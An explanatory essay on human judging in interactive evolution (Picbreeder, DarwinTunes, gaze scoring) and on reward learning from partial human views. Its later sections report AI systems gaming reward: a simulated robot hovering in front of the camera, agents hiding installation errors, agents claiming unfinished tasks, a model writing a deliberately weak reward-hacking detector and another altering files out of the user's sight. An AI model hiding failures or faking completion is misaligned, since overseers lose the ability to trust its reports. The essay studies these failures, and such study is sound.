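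This pattern has other explanations. The networks tend to produce symmetrical images, and faces are symmetrical. Descendants of a face often remain faces, so one popular ancestor can fill a category. The site also suggested tags as people typed, which would have helped make common tags more common. The pull was not overwhelming, since the ten tags together covered only 14.2 per cent of the pictures.

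Picbreeder's front page promoted the top-rated pictures (those with at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more), the most-branched pictures and the best new ones. On average, 1.09 users branched from a top-rated picture, compared with 0.27 for pictures in general. The top-rated pictures may have been better starting points, or more people may have seen them. Each top-rated picture also had an average of 0.37 offspring that became top-rated themselves, compared with 0.09 for pictures in general, and Secretan and colleagues take this to justify promoting promising designs. But both ratios are about four to one, so top-rated pictures could have had more top-rated offspring simply because they had more offspring, each with only an ordinary chance of success.

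The front page would therefore have magnified any advantage a picture had, including an undeserved one. We cannot tell from it what the first few raters had liked. The designers partly offset the front page's effect by also showing eight random pictures on every visit, and most top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents.

A few people also had a great deal of influence. The ten users who published the most pictures, about two per cent of those registered, produced over half of the top-rated ones. They may have succeeded because they published so much, rather than because they had learned what catches the eye. One of them published over 2,500 pictures, around a third of the whole site. Since most visitors only looked, the pictures represent the taste of a small group more than that of the public.

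### When appeal is the aim

If people breed pictures purely for enjoyment and select the ones they enjoy, there seems to be no gap between the measure and the aim, and so nothing to game. Even a garish picture is a success if its breeder enjoys it. Secretan and colleagues describe Picbreeder's goal in much this way, as accumulating pictures that interest at least one user. A published picture has more or less met that goal, because somebody found it interesting enough to publish.

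The argument is sound, but it assumes that people's choices in the moment match what they like. In the snack experiments, people sometimes took the brighter snack over one they had ranked higher, so their choices went against their own preferences. Similarly, a user may click on a picture because it stands out and be bored with it a minute later.

The gap could be wider in a system that responds to where people look instead of what they click. *Hands-free Evolution of 3D-printable Objects via Eye Tracking* (2013) explores evolving objects by tracking a person's gaze, and anticipates consumer devices that use "passive or involuntary interactions". People also look at things they dislike, so a shape that holds their gaze by being unpleasant could do well. Picbreeder has some protection against this because publishing a picture is a second, more deliberate decision after selecting it, and the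 picture has further descendants on the site only if somebody chooses to branch from it.

Users could also game Picbreeder's ratings. The site ranked users by how many of their pictures from the past 120 days had become top-rated. Three friends could make a picture top-rated by giving it a good rating, whatever they thought of it. There is no sign that anyone did this, but it would have been ordinary specification gaming, because the average rating was supposed to reflect what the community liked.

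The argument fails altogether when the picture is meant to be evidence of something else, as with the two skulls. The trained copy is just as good for someone who only wants a picture of a skull, but someone who wants a network to build on cannot tell from the pictures which of the two networks to choose.

The same difficulty arises in practical uses of interactive evolution. Secretan and colleagues mention police sketches, where a witness picks out the faces that look most like a suspect. A face can become more convincing to the witness while growing less like the real one, so the witness's satisfaction is not enough when the purpose is to find a particular person. They also imagine furniture companies letting the public breed new designs and manufacturing the most popular. People can judge whether a chair looks good, but they can't tell from a picture whether it will bear a person's weight.

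## Novelty, fatigue and machine stand-ins for the selector

A witness who breeds a suspect's face has to keep paying attention through one screen of pictures after another, and few people do this for long. Woolley and Stanley's *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* (2014) cites Takagi's estimate that a typical session lasts 10 to 20 generations. At about 20 pictures per screen, that is 200 to 400 pictures. *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack, 2011) reports similar session lengths among people who bred abstract images, online and in a Melbourne gallery, for as long as they liked. Among 96 usable responses, the median session lasted 9.5 generations and the mean was about 13.

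### Boredom and the pull of the new

Fatigue does no harm to what has already evolved if the selector stops, but a tired selector who carries on may choose worse. They may look at each picture more briefly, and in the snack experiments brightness mattered most when glances were short. They may also grow bored with a style they liked ten screens earlier and show novelty bias, which means favouring an output because it differs from what the judge has just seen.

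Few studies directly measure novelty bias in selectors. A good test would show people the same picture after a run of similar pictures and after a run of different ones, and compare how often they chose it. The available evidence is less specific. *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* (Suga, Ogata and Sugano, 2008) reports that preferences change easily during interaction, but this could be because people learn something rather than because they favor novelty. *Analysis of Changes Occurring to Interactive Evolutionary Computation Users* (Take, Onishi and colleagues) suggests that people who evaluate candidates repeatedly may become more aware of what they prefer.

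The gallery study comes closer to a test of novelty bias. Each screen showed 16 images, 15 of them bred mostly from the user's previous choice. The computer added the sixteenth by one of three methods, assigned to each user at random. The first method created a completely new image. The second bred 160 candidates and added the one that differed most from a memory of 12,000 earlier images, measured by variation in hue, variation in saturation and spread of brightness. The third searched for an image whose offspring would be unlike anything in the memory. Users picked the completely new images fairly often but seldom picked those from the other two methods. If people were strongly drawn to anything different, they should have often picked the images chosen for their difference. This is only weak evidence against novelty bias, because the sessions were short and a difference in three colour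 statistics may look small to a person.

Novelty bias would also affect a population differently from a steady bias towards brightness. In the earlier example, a steady bias raised the share of bright pictures to about 77 per cent in 20 generations. If whichever kind was rarer then won 53 times in 100, the share of bright pictures would fall back to about half in another 20 generations and stay near there, even though the selector kept choosing. But if "new" means brighter than the last screen, each screen sets a higher standard for the next and the pictures become steadily more extreme.

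### Novelty as a way out of a dead end

Sometimes a search needs more variety than the selector would find without help. Woolley and Stanley had people evolve neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot senses nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. A written objective that rewards robots for ending close to the goal leads the search into dead ends, where robots score well but cannot get any further. On the harder of two mazes, only 4 of 30 runs with this objective produced a robot that got through.

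Novelty search ignores the goal and scores a robot by how unusual its final position is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the robot's final position, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions of other robots, including earlier ones kept in an archive. The researchers set k to 15. A robot that stops where many others have stopped gets a low score, so the search spreads out through the maze.

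Woolley and Stanley combined this with human choice. The user saw the paths of 12 robots, selected the promising ones and pressed one of three buttons. "Step" bred one new generation from them, "Novelty" ran a short novelty search starting from them, and "Optimize" improved them with the written objective. The table gives the average number of robots each method tested before one reached the goal, over 30 runs per maze.

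| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Person with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Person without novelty search | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Written objective with the route marked | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Written objective, closeness to goal | 55,066 | 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

The combination also required far fewer choices from users. On the hard maze they made 32 on average, compared with about 1,180 without the Novelty button. Most people needed more than one sitting to finish the longer runs, but they did finish them, so the limit of 10 to 20 generations depends partly on how determined the user is.

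The people could see the way through the maze, but that probably doesn't fully explain why they won. The version with the route marked rewarded robots for each point they passed along the correct path, yet it needed over three times as many tests as the combination. The two human-led versions are harder to compare because they differed in more than the Novelty button. In the version without the button, the researchers also made the random changes in the Step operation much larger, which may have made it harder to refine a good robot. The users of the combined system also already knew about novelty search and evolutionary algorithms.

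Novelty helped here under conditions that are missing when a bored person does the selecting. The archive covered the whole session, so a robot did not count as new if it returned to a place the search had left 20 generations earlier. A person who compares each screen only with the last few can lead the search back to the same places repeatedly. The user also chose when to ask for novelty, usually early on, and a formula determined whether the robot had reached the goal, so an unusual path that led nowhere could not count as a success even if it interested the user.

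### Music bred by thousands of listeners

Picbreeder dealt with fatigue by letting one user continue from another's picture. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) divided the work further in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*. On their website, DarwinTunes, 6,931 listeners rated short loops of sound over 2,513 generations. They gave 85,533 ratings (New Atlas, *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct*), or about 12 per person.

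Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012) describes the procedure, which used a population of 100 eight-second loops. Listeners rated each loop on a five-point scale from "can't stand it" to "love it". Once 20 loops had ratings, the program paired the ten best and replaced all 20 with the pairs' 20 offspring.

Ratings collected during such a run can mislead, because listeners may become harder to please as the music improves. The researchers therefore had people rate 2,000 loops from across the run without knowing which generation each came from. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off. Chord clarity and rhythmic complexity, measured by computer, followed a similar course. Both were much lower by generation 100 in a control population that evolved without listeners, so people's choices had made a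 difference.

To find out why progress stopped, MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation, which divides evolutionary change into two parts. If z is a loop's appeal, w is its number of offspring, and Δz is the difference in appeal between its offspring and itself, then

change in average appeal = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of offspring. The first term measures how strongly listeners favour appealing loops. The second measures how much appeal is gained or lost between parents and offspring. Suppose that the ten winners are on average 0.3 points better than their batch, but their offspring are 0.3 points worse than they are. The terms then cancel, and the music stops improving even though listeners are still choosing well.

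The researchers concluded that this second term was mostly to blame. MacCallum told New Atlas that as the tunes became more complex, random mixing broke up good combinations, so an offspring might get two basslines or two melodies. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* adds that the loops had not reached the peak of appeal that the researchers estimated from chords and rhythm. Mutation may also spoil complex music more easily, according to the article, an explanation that, like MacCallum's, does not involve tired or fickle listeners.

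Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, object that the DarwinTunes experiment exaggerates the role of selection in culture. Its changes were rare and random, but people who pass on songs or words alter them in ways that suit their own minds. Kirby's earlier experiments showed that artificial languages can acquire basic properties of real ones without selection, as people learn them from each other. This is a good objection to DarwinTunes as a model of musical history, but it does not undermine the finding that listeners' choices improved the loops.

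Listeners rated eight seconds at a time, so a loop's rating didn't suffer if it would have become tiresome after a minute. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the music was listenable and danceable but that nobody would want to hear it all night.

### Paid strangers and borrowed ratings

A designer without thousands of volunteers can pay workers on an online marketplace to choose. New workers replace tired ones, and the task does not have to be fun. But a worker paid a fixed sum per choice earns no more by choosing carefully, and quick choices tend to favour what stands out. The designer can spend less by using a formula for visual appeal to select the first generations and paying people only after that. But the workers can then choose only among the kinds of picture that scored well on the formula.

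Another remedy is to ask one person fewer questions. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, keep a large population but show the user only a few members every few generations. The user picks the best, or the best and the worst, and the program scores every other candidate by its similarity to those picks. This needed about a tenth as many user evaluations as an ordinary interactive search with a small population.

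Under this scheme, the search selects for resemblance to the user's favourite. No candidate can score higher than the favourite, even one the user would have preferred. If the user picked the favourite because it was bright or merely different, candidates that resemble it also score higher. The test could not reveal such effects because the users were simulated. The task was to fill a string of 100 digits with ones, and the researchers imitated human inconsistency with random noise, which does not capture a consistent bias. In the team's earlier work, which combined the user's picks with a written objective, the written objective accounted for much of the improvement.

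Quiroz and colleagues also describe a system by Henmi and colleagues that learns to predict a user's ratings. Until it has enough data on a new user, it uses the model of an earlier user who made similar choices. This saves effort when the two users agree, but when they don't, the earlier user's taste shapes the first generations, and the new user can choose only among descendants of those generations.

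### Gaze as the score

Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC*, propose that the user should not have to choose at all. The user looks at the screen and says when they have finished, while a camera tracks their eyes. The program assumes that the more a person looks at a candidate, the better it is, and calculates

score = αd + βt + γp

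where d is how long the person looked at the candidate, t is how many times their gaze moved to it, and p is the average width of their pupils while they looked. The weights α, β and γ have to come from experiments. The researchers expected the method to at least double the number of generations a person could get through.

In their first test, users moved a mouse to wherever they were looking, because an eye tracker was too expensive. The task was to evolve the lightest possible colour from eight patches on a screen. The colours became lighter over the first nine generations. But users could also click on a favourite, which affected its score, so the result cannot show that gaze alone would have been enough. The researchers gave no quantitative results.

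They then used a real eye tracker. In *Towards a human eye behavior model by applying Data Mining Techniques* (Pallez, Brisson and Baccino, 2008), 81 people looked at 7,350 screens of eight random colours to find the lightest on each. The researchers divided the colours into five equal classes, from darkest to lightest, and trained a program to predict a colour's class from the gaze data. It was right 28.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

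This understates how useful gaze is, because a breeding program only has to find good parents. Of the colours that the program put in the lightest class, 41 per cent belonged there and 26 per cent belonged in the next lightest. The classes also applied to all the colours in the experiment, while people compared only the eight in front of them, so the lightest colour on a dark screen might have been only moderately light. But the program put 39 per cent of the lightest colours in the darkest class. People never looked directly at some patches, perhaps because they could judge them from the corner of an eye, so a good candidate can score badly because it was easy to assess.

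The task also suited scoring by gaze, because people knew exactly what to look for and light patches may attract the eye anyway. Somebody breeding pictures with no particular aim has less reason to direct their gaze, so salience can influence it more. In the account by Towal, Mormann and Koch, salience acts only through the gaze, and value drives the final decision. Scoring by gaze removes that decision, so the time someone spends studying a picture counts in its favour even if they would have rejected it when choosing by click.

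Each part of the formula could reward something other than quality. Pictures that are hard to make out take longer to look at, and a person who looks back and forth between two pictures may be struggling to tell them apart. The researchers put no candidate in the centre of the screen because eyes tend to go there and often cross it on the way elsewhere. That removes the advantage of a central position, but designers can't remove every feature of a picture that attracts the eye.

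Pupil width is an even more doubtful measure. Pallez and colleagues treat a narrower pupil as a sign of concentration, although psychologists generally find that pupils widen with mental effort. Pupils also narrow in bright light, and the participants' average pupil width changed when the experiment moved to another office. If narrower pupils counted towards a higher score, a picture could score higher just by being bright.

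Pallez and colleagues hoped that gaze would also reveal when a user was tired. Someone who looks at each screen for less and less time may be bored. But they acknowledge the same pattern could mean the user is quickly approaching a very good solution. Neither experiment used real gaze data to steer an evolving population, so it remains untested whether pictures bred this way would become more attractive or just harder to look away from.

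### Automatic critics

Some designers have replaced the person with a program that judges art. Kowaliw and colleagues mention neural networks trained on successful examples of art, an approach Baluja and colleagues tried in 1994, and formulas based on how complex an image is and how well it compresses. A trained network is likely to favour images that resemble those people liked in the past, and a formula for complexity favours complex images whether or not anyone enjoys them. In 2011, Kowaliw and colleagues still thought a person needed to be involved.

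Their gallery study shows how a search can do well on an automatic measure without achieving its purpose. The method that added the most different image was meant to offer users something new, and by its own measure it did. Afterwards, users rated all the images they had been offered from 1 (novel) to 5 (repetitive). The average was 3.43 with this method, which is more repetitive than the 2.72 when the added image was completely random, although with 25 and 30 users the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The researchers attribute the higher rating to the added images pushing the population away from the direction the user had chosen.

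The method that judged an image by its offspring did better, averaging 2.42. Users seldom picked its images either, but an unpicked image could still mate with the user's favourite and influence the next screen. Measuring what an image could lead to seems to have worked better than measuring how different it was from all the others.

Large language models and image models can now compare outputs and judge which is more interesting, drawing on far more than three colour statistics. They learn what counts as interesting largely from what people have written and made, so they can pick up people's biases along with their taste. They also don't get tired, so a search can show them far more outputs than a person could judge. A person stops after a few hundred pictures, but the automated maze searches could test up to 250,000 robots in a run. With a fixed judge, a longer search is more likely to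 find outputs that the judge overrates. This happened in the Pong experiment, where the policy learned to prolong rallies without scoring after the researchers stopped collecting human comparisons.

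## The robot that appeared to grasp: judging from a partial view

Fresh human comparisons corrected the policy in the Pong experiment, but they do not help when people cannot see what is wrong. In the best-known case, researchers were training a simulated robot to grasp an object. OpenAI reported in June 2017 that the robot put its manipulator, the gripping end of its arm, between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw the scene through that camera and approved. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters estimate depth.

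The published account is only a few sentences and an animation. OpenAI never published how many comparisons the raters made, how often the robot hovered or really grasped the object before and after the white lines were added, or whether the lines helped on any other task. The case shows that raters can approve a false grasp, but not how often this happens or how reliable the remedy is.

Later accounts have added to the story. Krakovna and colleagues credit it to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, but that paper contains no grasping task. Its closest task requires a robot arm to bring a green dot near a red one. Krakovna and colleagues also write that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator", which makes the behaviour sound like a deliberate trick. Neither their account nor OpenAI's gives any evidence that the policy had a representation of the rater. The robot was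 also simulated. OpenAI describes its tests as simulated robotics and Atari games, and the caption to Krakovna and colleagues' animation describes a simulated hand.

### How training arrives at a false grasp

A picture from one camera shows the direction of each thing in view but not its distance. A hand anywhere on the line between the camera and an object will cover the object in the picture. A hand nearer the camera looks larger, but this helps only a viewer who knows how large the hand should look.

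Nobody has published a record of the training, but the 2017 method suggests how it probably went:

1. The arm starts by moving at random. In some clips the hand happens to pass in front of the object, and in others it stays well to one side.
2. A rater compares two clips and picks the one in which the hand seems to be on the object. Given the picture, this is a sensible answer.
3. From many such answers, the reward model learns to predict a high reward when the hand is in line with the object, whatever its distance from the camera.
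4. The policy changes so as to earn more of this predicted reward. A real grasp requires the hand to reach the right depth and close on the object, while hovering only requires it to be somewhere on the line. The policy is therefore likely to find hovering first.
5. The next clips show more hovering. Raters prefer those in which the hand covers the object most convincingly, so fresh comparisons strengthen the behaviour instead of correcting it.

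As with the barnyard grass, none of these steps requires predicting what a person will think, because the camera's position affects the policy only through the raters' answers.

The reward model may have had the information that the raters lacked. In the 2017 robotics tasks, its input was numbers describing the simulation, such as positions and velocities, not the video. If the grasping task used the same kind of input, the reward model could in principle have distinguished a hand on the object from a hand in front of it. But the raters' answers did not train it to score the two differently.

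### The return as it looks to the judge

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of training on human judgments under partial observation, where the judge sees only some of what happened and must guess the rest. The theory also applies beyond robots, for example when a user rates a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages the chatbot read.

Let s be the full sequence of events in one attempt at a task, and let G(s) be its true return, meaning its total value to a judge who could see everything. The actual judge sees only O(s), the part of the events that is visible, and forms a belief about what lies behind it. Let B(s′ | O(s)) be the probability that the judge gives to a possible sequence s′ after seeing O(s). The return as it looks to the judge is the average over these possibilities:

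G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum runs over every sequence s′ that the judge considers possible. Suppose that a real grasp is worth 10 and a hovering hand is worth 0. A rater who sees the hand over the object thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a real grasp. Both behaviours then have a G_obs of 8, because they look the same.

Lang and colleagues assume that the judge compares two attempts according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but with G_obs in place of the true return. Ordinary RLHF takes no account of the judge's limited view. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns G_obs and trains the policy to maximise it. (It learns G_obs only up to a constant added to every return, which makes no difference to which policy is best.)

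The judge can be wrong about an attempt in either direction:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

In the example, the rater overestimates hovering by 8 and underestimates the real grasp by 2. A policy π may produce different sequences on different attempts, so let J(π) be its average true return, J_obs(π) its average apparent return, and E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) its average overestimation and underestimation errors.

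Lang and colleagues then define two ways a policy can go wrong, comparing it with a policy that has the highest true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent return are both higher than the best policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than the best policy's, but its true return is also lower. In overjustification, the policy keeps the judge better informed about its good work but gives up true return to do so.

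Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, gave everyday examples in a podcast interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but would rather play might sweep the dirt under the couch. This is deceptive inflation, because the parents think the house is cleaner than it is. Or the child could carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see the work. This is overjustification, because the detour slows the cleaning and interrupts the parents' television.

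The child in these examples knows what the parents will think, but the definitions do not require this. Emmons told Filan that the team deliberately left the agent's internal processes out of the definitions so that behaviour learned by trial and error would count. In a blog post also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang explains that a system can meet the definition without wanting to cause a false belief. The hovering robot would meet it as long as hovering looked better on average than real attempts to grasp, some of which would visibly fail.

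This is a broad use of the word "deceptive", and a reader who reserves it for intentional acts can call the behaviour misleading instead. Even so, the word does not cover every failure to inform. In Emmons's example, a robot never reads a phone book aloud, so its owner does not learn the names on page 79. This does not count as deceptive inflation, because the owner does not care about the names and the best policy would not have read them out either.

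### Why one of the two failures must occur

Lang and colleagues' main result, Theorem 4.5, concerns a policy that looks best to the judge but is not truly best. Such a policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is truly best but does not look best.

The proof is short. For any sequence, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) always equals G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over the sequences that a policy produces gives

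J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

When the best-looking policy replaces the truly best one, the apparent return J_obs rises and the true return J falls, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, so the overestimation error has risen, the underestimation error has fallen, or both. If the overestimation error has risen, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because its apparent return has also risen. If the underestimation error has fallen, the policy shows overjustification, because its true return has also fallen.

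*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the same relation. A worse policy can look best only if the judge's errors raise its score, relative to the better policy's, by at least as much as its true return falls short. So if the judge's errors on any two policies never differ by more than 1 point, training on those judgments can lose at most 1 point of true return.

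The proof is simple arithmetic, so the argument depends on its assumptions. The same events must always look the same to the judge, although different events may look alike. The judge must average over possibilities and choose by the formula, and the training must have unlimited comparisons and find the policy with the highest apparent return. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not calculate in this way, and they consider the assumption generous because real judges probably make further mistakes. The theorem also does not show how often the best-looking policy differs from the truly best one, or by how much.

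A judge who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about the environment would be right about the policy's returns on average, even without seeing anything, so J_obs would equal J. But raters judge clips while training is still changing the policy, and they have little way of knowing what it does out of sight.

Lang's blog post points out that when each answer is either right or wrong and the judge either accepts or rejects it, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. Suppose that 40 per cent of a system's answers are wrong and the judge accepts a quarter of those. The overestimation error is 0.10, and the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, is 25 per cent. Training could raise the false positive rate by making wrong answers more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via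 RLHF* (2024) examines this danger.

### An agent that can hide its errors

Lang and colleagues give an example in which an agent sets up software on a user's computer and the judge sees only the log. The agent first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip. It can then stop, or it can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on the chip, either with a normal log or with error messages switched off.

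Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and successfully installing CUDA earns 10 more. A failed attempt to install CUDA loses 5 points, plus a penalty r if the agent hid the failure, because the judge dislikes concealment. A successful installation appears in the log whether or not error messages are on. If the log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Let h, the judge's suspicion, be the probability they assign to a hidden failure when they see such a log.

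If the agent stopped after installing the drivers, the true return is 1. If it hid a failure, the true return is 1 − 5 − r, or −4 − r. To the judge, the silent log is therefore worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A failure that appears in the log is worth −4. Hiding the failure looks better when 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which is to say when

h < 5 / (5 + r)

With a penalty of 1, hiding stops being worthwhile once the judge's suspicion exceeds five-sixths, or about 83 per cent. The threshold falls as the penalty rises, to 50 per cent for a penalty of 5 and 20 per cent for a penalty of 20. A judge who strongly dislikes concealment therefore needs less suspicion to discourage it.

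The following table shows the average returns when the penalty is 1 and CUDA has a 50 per cent chance of installing successfully. They come from the formulas in the paper's appendix.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return at 50% suspicion | Apparent return at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with a normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
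| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The agent does best by trying CUDA with a normal log. But a judge who sees a 50 per cent chance that a log mentioning only the drivers conceals a failure will train the agent to hide errors. Hiding errors looks 1 point better to this judge but is half a point worse, an overestimation error of 1.5 points. Once the agent has learned to hide errors, every such log conceals a failure, so the judge should be 100 per cent suspicious. The judge can't learn this from the logs, however. At 90 per cent suspicion, the normal log looks best and training finds the right policy.

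Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by training a learner on the choices of a simulated judge, across many combinations of suspicion and penalty. The learner switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the arithmetic and the training procedure, but it doesn't show how suspicious real people are when they read a log.

### When suspicion is not enough

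The example might suggest that judges should simply assume the worst. This advice fails if CUDA is unlikely to install. An attempt is worth making only if the chance of success is above one-third, because a success gains 10 points and a failure loses 5. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the returns are:

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return at 50% suspicion | Apparent return at 90% suspicion |
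|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with a normal log | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

The agent should now stop after installing the drivers. At 50 per cent suspicion, training again leads it to hide errors. At 90 per cent, it learns to try CUDA with a normal log, although the attempt will probably fail, because failing openly avoids the suspicion that it has failed in secret. This is overjustification, and it lowers true return by 3.5 points.

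In this case no level of suspicion leads to the right policy, because trying CUDA with errors hidden looks better on average than stopping. If the installation fails, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped, and if it succeeds, the judge sees a success.

Filan suggested to Emmons that overjustification is a burden people bear because they have to worry about deception. Emmons agreed, but found it hopeful that the training that rewards an agent for hiding its failures also rewards it for showing people work they would have underrated. Filan also raised the problem that training can make a judge's belief about the agent wrong. A judge who thinks the agent is probably hiding things may train it to go to great lengths to prove its honesty, while a judge who thinks this very unlikely may train it to hide things.

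In another example by Lang and colleagues, an agent can install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy has a 50 per cent chance of installing successfully. The normal log records only errors, so a successful installation of NumPy leaves no trace. The agent can also produce a detailed log, which shows that the installation succeeded but annoys the judge and lowers the agent's score by 1 point. If the judge thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that a log with no mention of NumPy means success, the agent learns to skip NumPy and gets credit for work it has not done. If the judge thinks the chance is lower, the agent learns to produce the detailed log. It never learns the best policy, which is to install NumPy with the normal log.

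The problem also does not depend on judges choosing by the Bradley–Terry formula. Lang and colleagues describe a situation with three actions, two of which look identical to the judge. The best action is one of these two, but it occasionally leads to the same state as the third. The grasping robot can be described the same way. A real grasp looks identical to a hovering hand, but an attempt to grasp sometimes visibly misses, while hovering never does. Raters therefore cannot make real grasping the winning policy, however they choose between the two pictures. If their choices score a hand over the object above a miss, training favours hovering, which produces that picture most reliably. If they score the miss higher, training favours missing. If the scores are equal, grasping has no advantage.

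### Telling the learner what the judge cannot see

The problem arises partly because the learner treats the judge's choices as if the judge had seen everything. Lang and colleagues tried giving the learner the judge's belief B. The learner then searches for rewards that, when averaged over what the judge believed might have happened, would produce the judge's choices. In principle, this lets it work out what the judge values rather than what looks good to them.

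The researchers tested this on the two software examples with a penalty of 1. A simulated judge supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible sequences. They repeated the training ten times in each case and got the same policy every time.

| Task and chance of success | Judge's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | Informed learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal log |
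| CUDA, 10% | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Normal log | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% chance of a silent success | Stops | Normal log | Normal log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% chance of a silent success | Long log | Normal log | Normal log |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, and the informed learner found the best policy in three. The informed learner failed on CUDA because the judge's choices did not contain enough information, not because it lacked data or had the wrong belief.

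When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether error messages were on or off. A learner can therefore infer only the average value of these two outcomes from the judge's choices, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is. Suppose the judge considers them equally likely and each is worth 10 points. If a success with errors on were instead worth −10 and a success with errors off were worth 30, the average would still be 10, and the judge would make the same choices. A learner that infers the second pair of values has a strong incentive to switch error messages off, and no number of further comparisons from the same judge will correct it.

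Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of all changes to the return function that a change in the rewards could produce and that average to zero under the judge's belief, whatever the judge sees. If the only such change is zero, unlimited comparisons determine the true return up to an added constant.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity about values, even though a silent log could mean either that the agent stopped after Python or that it installed NumPy successfully. The judge's choices between other logs, each with only one possible explanation, determine the value of stopping after Python. The learner also has the average value of the two explanations, so it can then calculate the value of a silent success.

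The CUDA example has the same ambiguity when the chance of success is 10 per cent, so the theory does not guarantee that the informed learner will find the best policy. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in that case to luck. The theory therefore supports only the two NumPy results. They also construct a case in which a return function that fits all the judge's choices leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would.

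A practical version would require an estimate of what each judge believes about what they cannot see, and these beliefs differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief produces only a small error in the inferred return. This is reassuring if someone can estimate the belief well. In a complicated environment, however, people don't have beliefs about every detail of what happened, so the researchers suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them, such as whether the installation worked.

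*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) offers a simpler approach when the reward model is no better than the judge at interpreting what the judge sees. During training, the reward model gets only what the judge saw, not the full sequence of events. In the grasping task, it would learn from the camera's picture without access to the hand's true position, so it could not mistake the hand's position in front of the object for what the raters liked. The aim is to then apply the trained model to full sequences, which provide more evidence than the raters had. This depends on the reward model interpreting the picture much as the raters did.

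OpenAI's white lines let raters tell a hovering hand from a real grasp, so there was no need to model the raters' beliefs. Changing what raters can see is more dependable than modeling their beliefs where it is possible, but someone first has to notice that the raters are missing something.

### Approval for unseen work

Systems based on language models now do much of their work out of sight, using search engines, files and other software. Li and colleagues observe that checking every action takes more work as tasks grow more complex, so evaluators judge mainly by the final result. They report several kinds of deceptive behaviour that emerged when small language models worked as agents in role-playing, question answering with a search tool and online shopping. Generally, these agents appear to have completed a task, but the record of their actions contradicts that appearance.

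Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues about a production language model assigned to build a detector for reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. The model could write instructions for the detector that looked credible but did not cover subtle cases, which Li and colleagues describe as deliberate. A judge who reads only the instructions may well approve them, because the fault shows only when somebody tries the detector on difficult examples.

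Lang's blog post describes a 2024 experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, that is closer to the hidden-error example. A user asked a model a question, and the model could alter a file out of the user's sight so that a welcome answer appeared true. Because this earned a high reward, reinforcement learning pushed the model towards doing it.

These cases support the theory's basic claim that a reward based on a partial view can favour misleading work. They are weaker evidence about human judges, since a program that checks only the final result misses the same things as a person who does so. An experiment with a built-in opportunity to cheat also doesn't show how often such opportunities arise in ordinary use. Unlike the grasping robot, a language model has learned a great deal about people from its training text and might be able to predict what a judge will overlook, but the theory applies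 whether or not it does so.

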